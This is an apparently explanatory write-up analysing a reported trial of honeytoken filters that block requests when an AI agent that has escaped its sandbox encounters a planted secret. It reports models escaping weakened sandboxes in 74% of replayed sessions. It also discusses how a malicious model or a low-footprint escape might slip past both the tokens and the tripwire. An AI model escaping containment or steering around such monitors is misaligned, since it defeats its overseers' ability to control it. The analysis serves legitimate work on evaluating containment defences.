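An AI agent works in a loop. The model generates a command, a program runs it, and the program sends the output back to the model in the next request. If that output contains a honeytoken, a filter that checks every request can detect the token and return an error before the request reaches the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes*, reports that business customers can set up such filters with their own tokens, and that Anthropic has released free software for doing so.

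To test how well this works, the researchers replayed sessions from Siren's weakened sandboxes and measured how often a honeytoken appeared in the text that the model would have received. A tripwire outside each inner sandbox had recorded whether the model got out.

| Replayed sessions | Number |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,753 |
| Tripwire recorded an escape | 1,294 |
| Escape recorded, and a token would have blocked a request | 1,209 |
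| Escape recorded, but no token would have blocked a request | 85 |

That gives a sensitivity of 1,209 / 1,294, or 93.4%. In 11 of the 1,209 cases, the model had already seen the secret before it was blocked. If only blocks that came before the model saw the secret count, the sensitivity is 92.6%.

A decoy's sensitivity can rarely be measured this directly. The tripwire detected escapes without using the honeytokens, so it also recorded the 85 that the tokens would have missed. If the researchers had counted only sessions in which a token turned up as escapes, the sensitivity would have been 100% by definition. The tripwire serves the same purpose as a cardholder's complaint, but it is faster and avoids the risk that the person reporting is lying.

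The researchers also avoided the problem of intent by not trying to measure it. The tripwire recorded only that an escape had happened, so the 93% is the share of all escapes that a token would have interrupted, whether the model was confused, overeager or malicious. That is a sensible measure for containment, because an owner will usually want to stop an agent that has left its sandbox, whatever its reasons. But tokens might not catch 93% of escapes by a model that was trying to do harm, because such a model might go to different places. If only one escape in 25 were of that kind, tokens could miss all of them and still catch more than 90% of escapes overall.

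If the 1,294 escapes were independent observations, chance alone would leave the figure uncertain by only about 1.4 points either way. But they came from Siren's 26 sandboxes, an average of about 50 each, and the 85 misses could be scattered across all of them or come almost entirely from two where the tokens were badly placed. In the second case, a company whose systems resembled either of those two would do much worse than the average. If sessions in the same sandbox had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,294 escapes would give only as much information as about 83 independent ones, and the range would widen to roughly 86% to 97%.

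The sessions were also unusual because the tripwire recorded an escape in 74% of them, far more often than the newest Claude models reached outside in Siren. Sensitivity can depend on the kind of escape, though not on how common escapes are. A model that escapes often may explore more once it is out, and so come across more tokens, than one that rarely leaves and then goes straight to a single file.

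### Missed escapes and false blocks

The tripwire is the reference standard, but it may have missed some escapes among the 459 sessions in which it recorded none. If it missed 100, the tokens' true sensitivity would be 87% if they would have caught none of those escapes and 94% if they would have caught all of them. The lower figure is the greater concern because the tripwire and the tokens both depend on the model touching something outside, so an escape that touches very little could get past both.

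Replaying the quiet sessions partly checks whether the tripwire missed any escapes. Suppose tokens turned up in 30 of these sessions, and a closer look confirmed that all 30 were escapes the tripwire had missed. The capture-recapture formula would then estimate 1,294 × 1,239 / 1,209, or about 1,326 escapes in all, including two that both methods missed. As with the naive and skilled attackers, that estimate would be too low if the two methods tended to miss the same escapes.

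Another gap concerns alarms in ordinary work. Anthropic recommends random strings of at least eight characters as tokens. Eight random letters and digits can form about 218 trillion strings, so a token will almost never appear in a request by coincidence. False blocks are more likely to result from people's actions. An administrator might ask an agent to list every password on a server, or an employee might paste a file that contains a token into a chat. An outsider who obtained a token could also insert it into an organization's prompts, which would block the organization's requests until it replaced the token.

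Siren's sessions can't show how often this would happen, since nobody in them was doing a company's normal work. Even if none of the 459 quiet sessions had contained a token, the false-positive rate could be as high as 0.65%. Precision within the trial would look excellent at almost any false-positive rate, because escapes were common. If a tenth of the quiet sessions had produced false blocks, 96% of all blocks would still have been correct.

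That would change in real use. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves an escape and tokens catch 93% of them. If the filter falsely blocked one in 1,000 harmless sessions, about 8% of blocks would be correct, compared with about 90% if it falsely blocked one in 100,000. A false block also does more harm than an ordinary false alarm, because it interrupts somebody's work. A company could cheaply measure the rate of false blocks before switching the blocking on, by placing the tokens and having the filter only record matches for a month.

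### A block that never happened

The trial didn't block any model. Replaying a session is a fair way to find when a block would have come, because a block can't change what the model did before it. After the block, the model might have reported the error and stopped, dropped the task or tried again, and the replay can't show which. "Interrupted" therefore describes the 93% accurately, while "prevented" would be too strong. The replay also counts an escape as interrupted even if the model had already changed something outside the sandbox before the token appeared.

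Experience with blocks may also change behavior. Nothing had stopped the models in these sessions, so they had no blocks to learn from. In the Tularosa study, half as many warned participants as unwarned ones tried to log in to a decoy. Models that encounter live blocks in training or deployment could become more cautious about boundaries, which is what a developer wants, or more cautious only about tokens. Either change would reduce the number of blocks.

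Anthropic could tell these apart by running Siren again with the filter on in a random half of the sessions. The tripwire would record escapes in both halves, and the researchers could compare how much each model did outside after the filter blocked it or would have blocked it. They would also have to repeat the comparison as models were blocked more often, because a model's sensitivity to its first block may not last.
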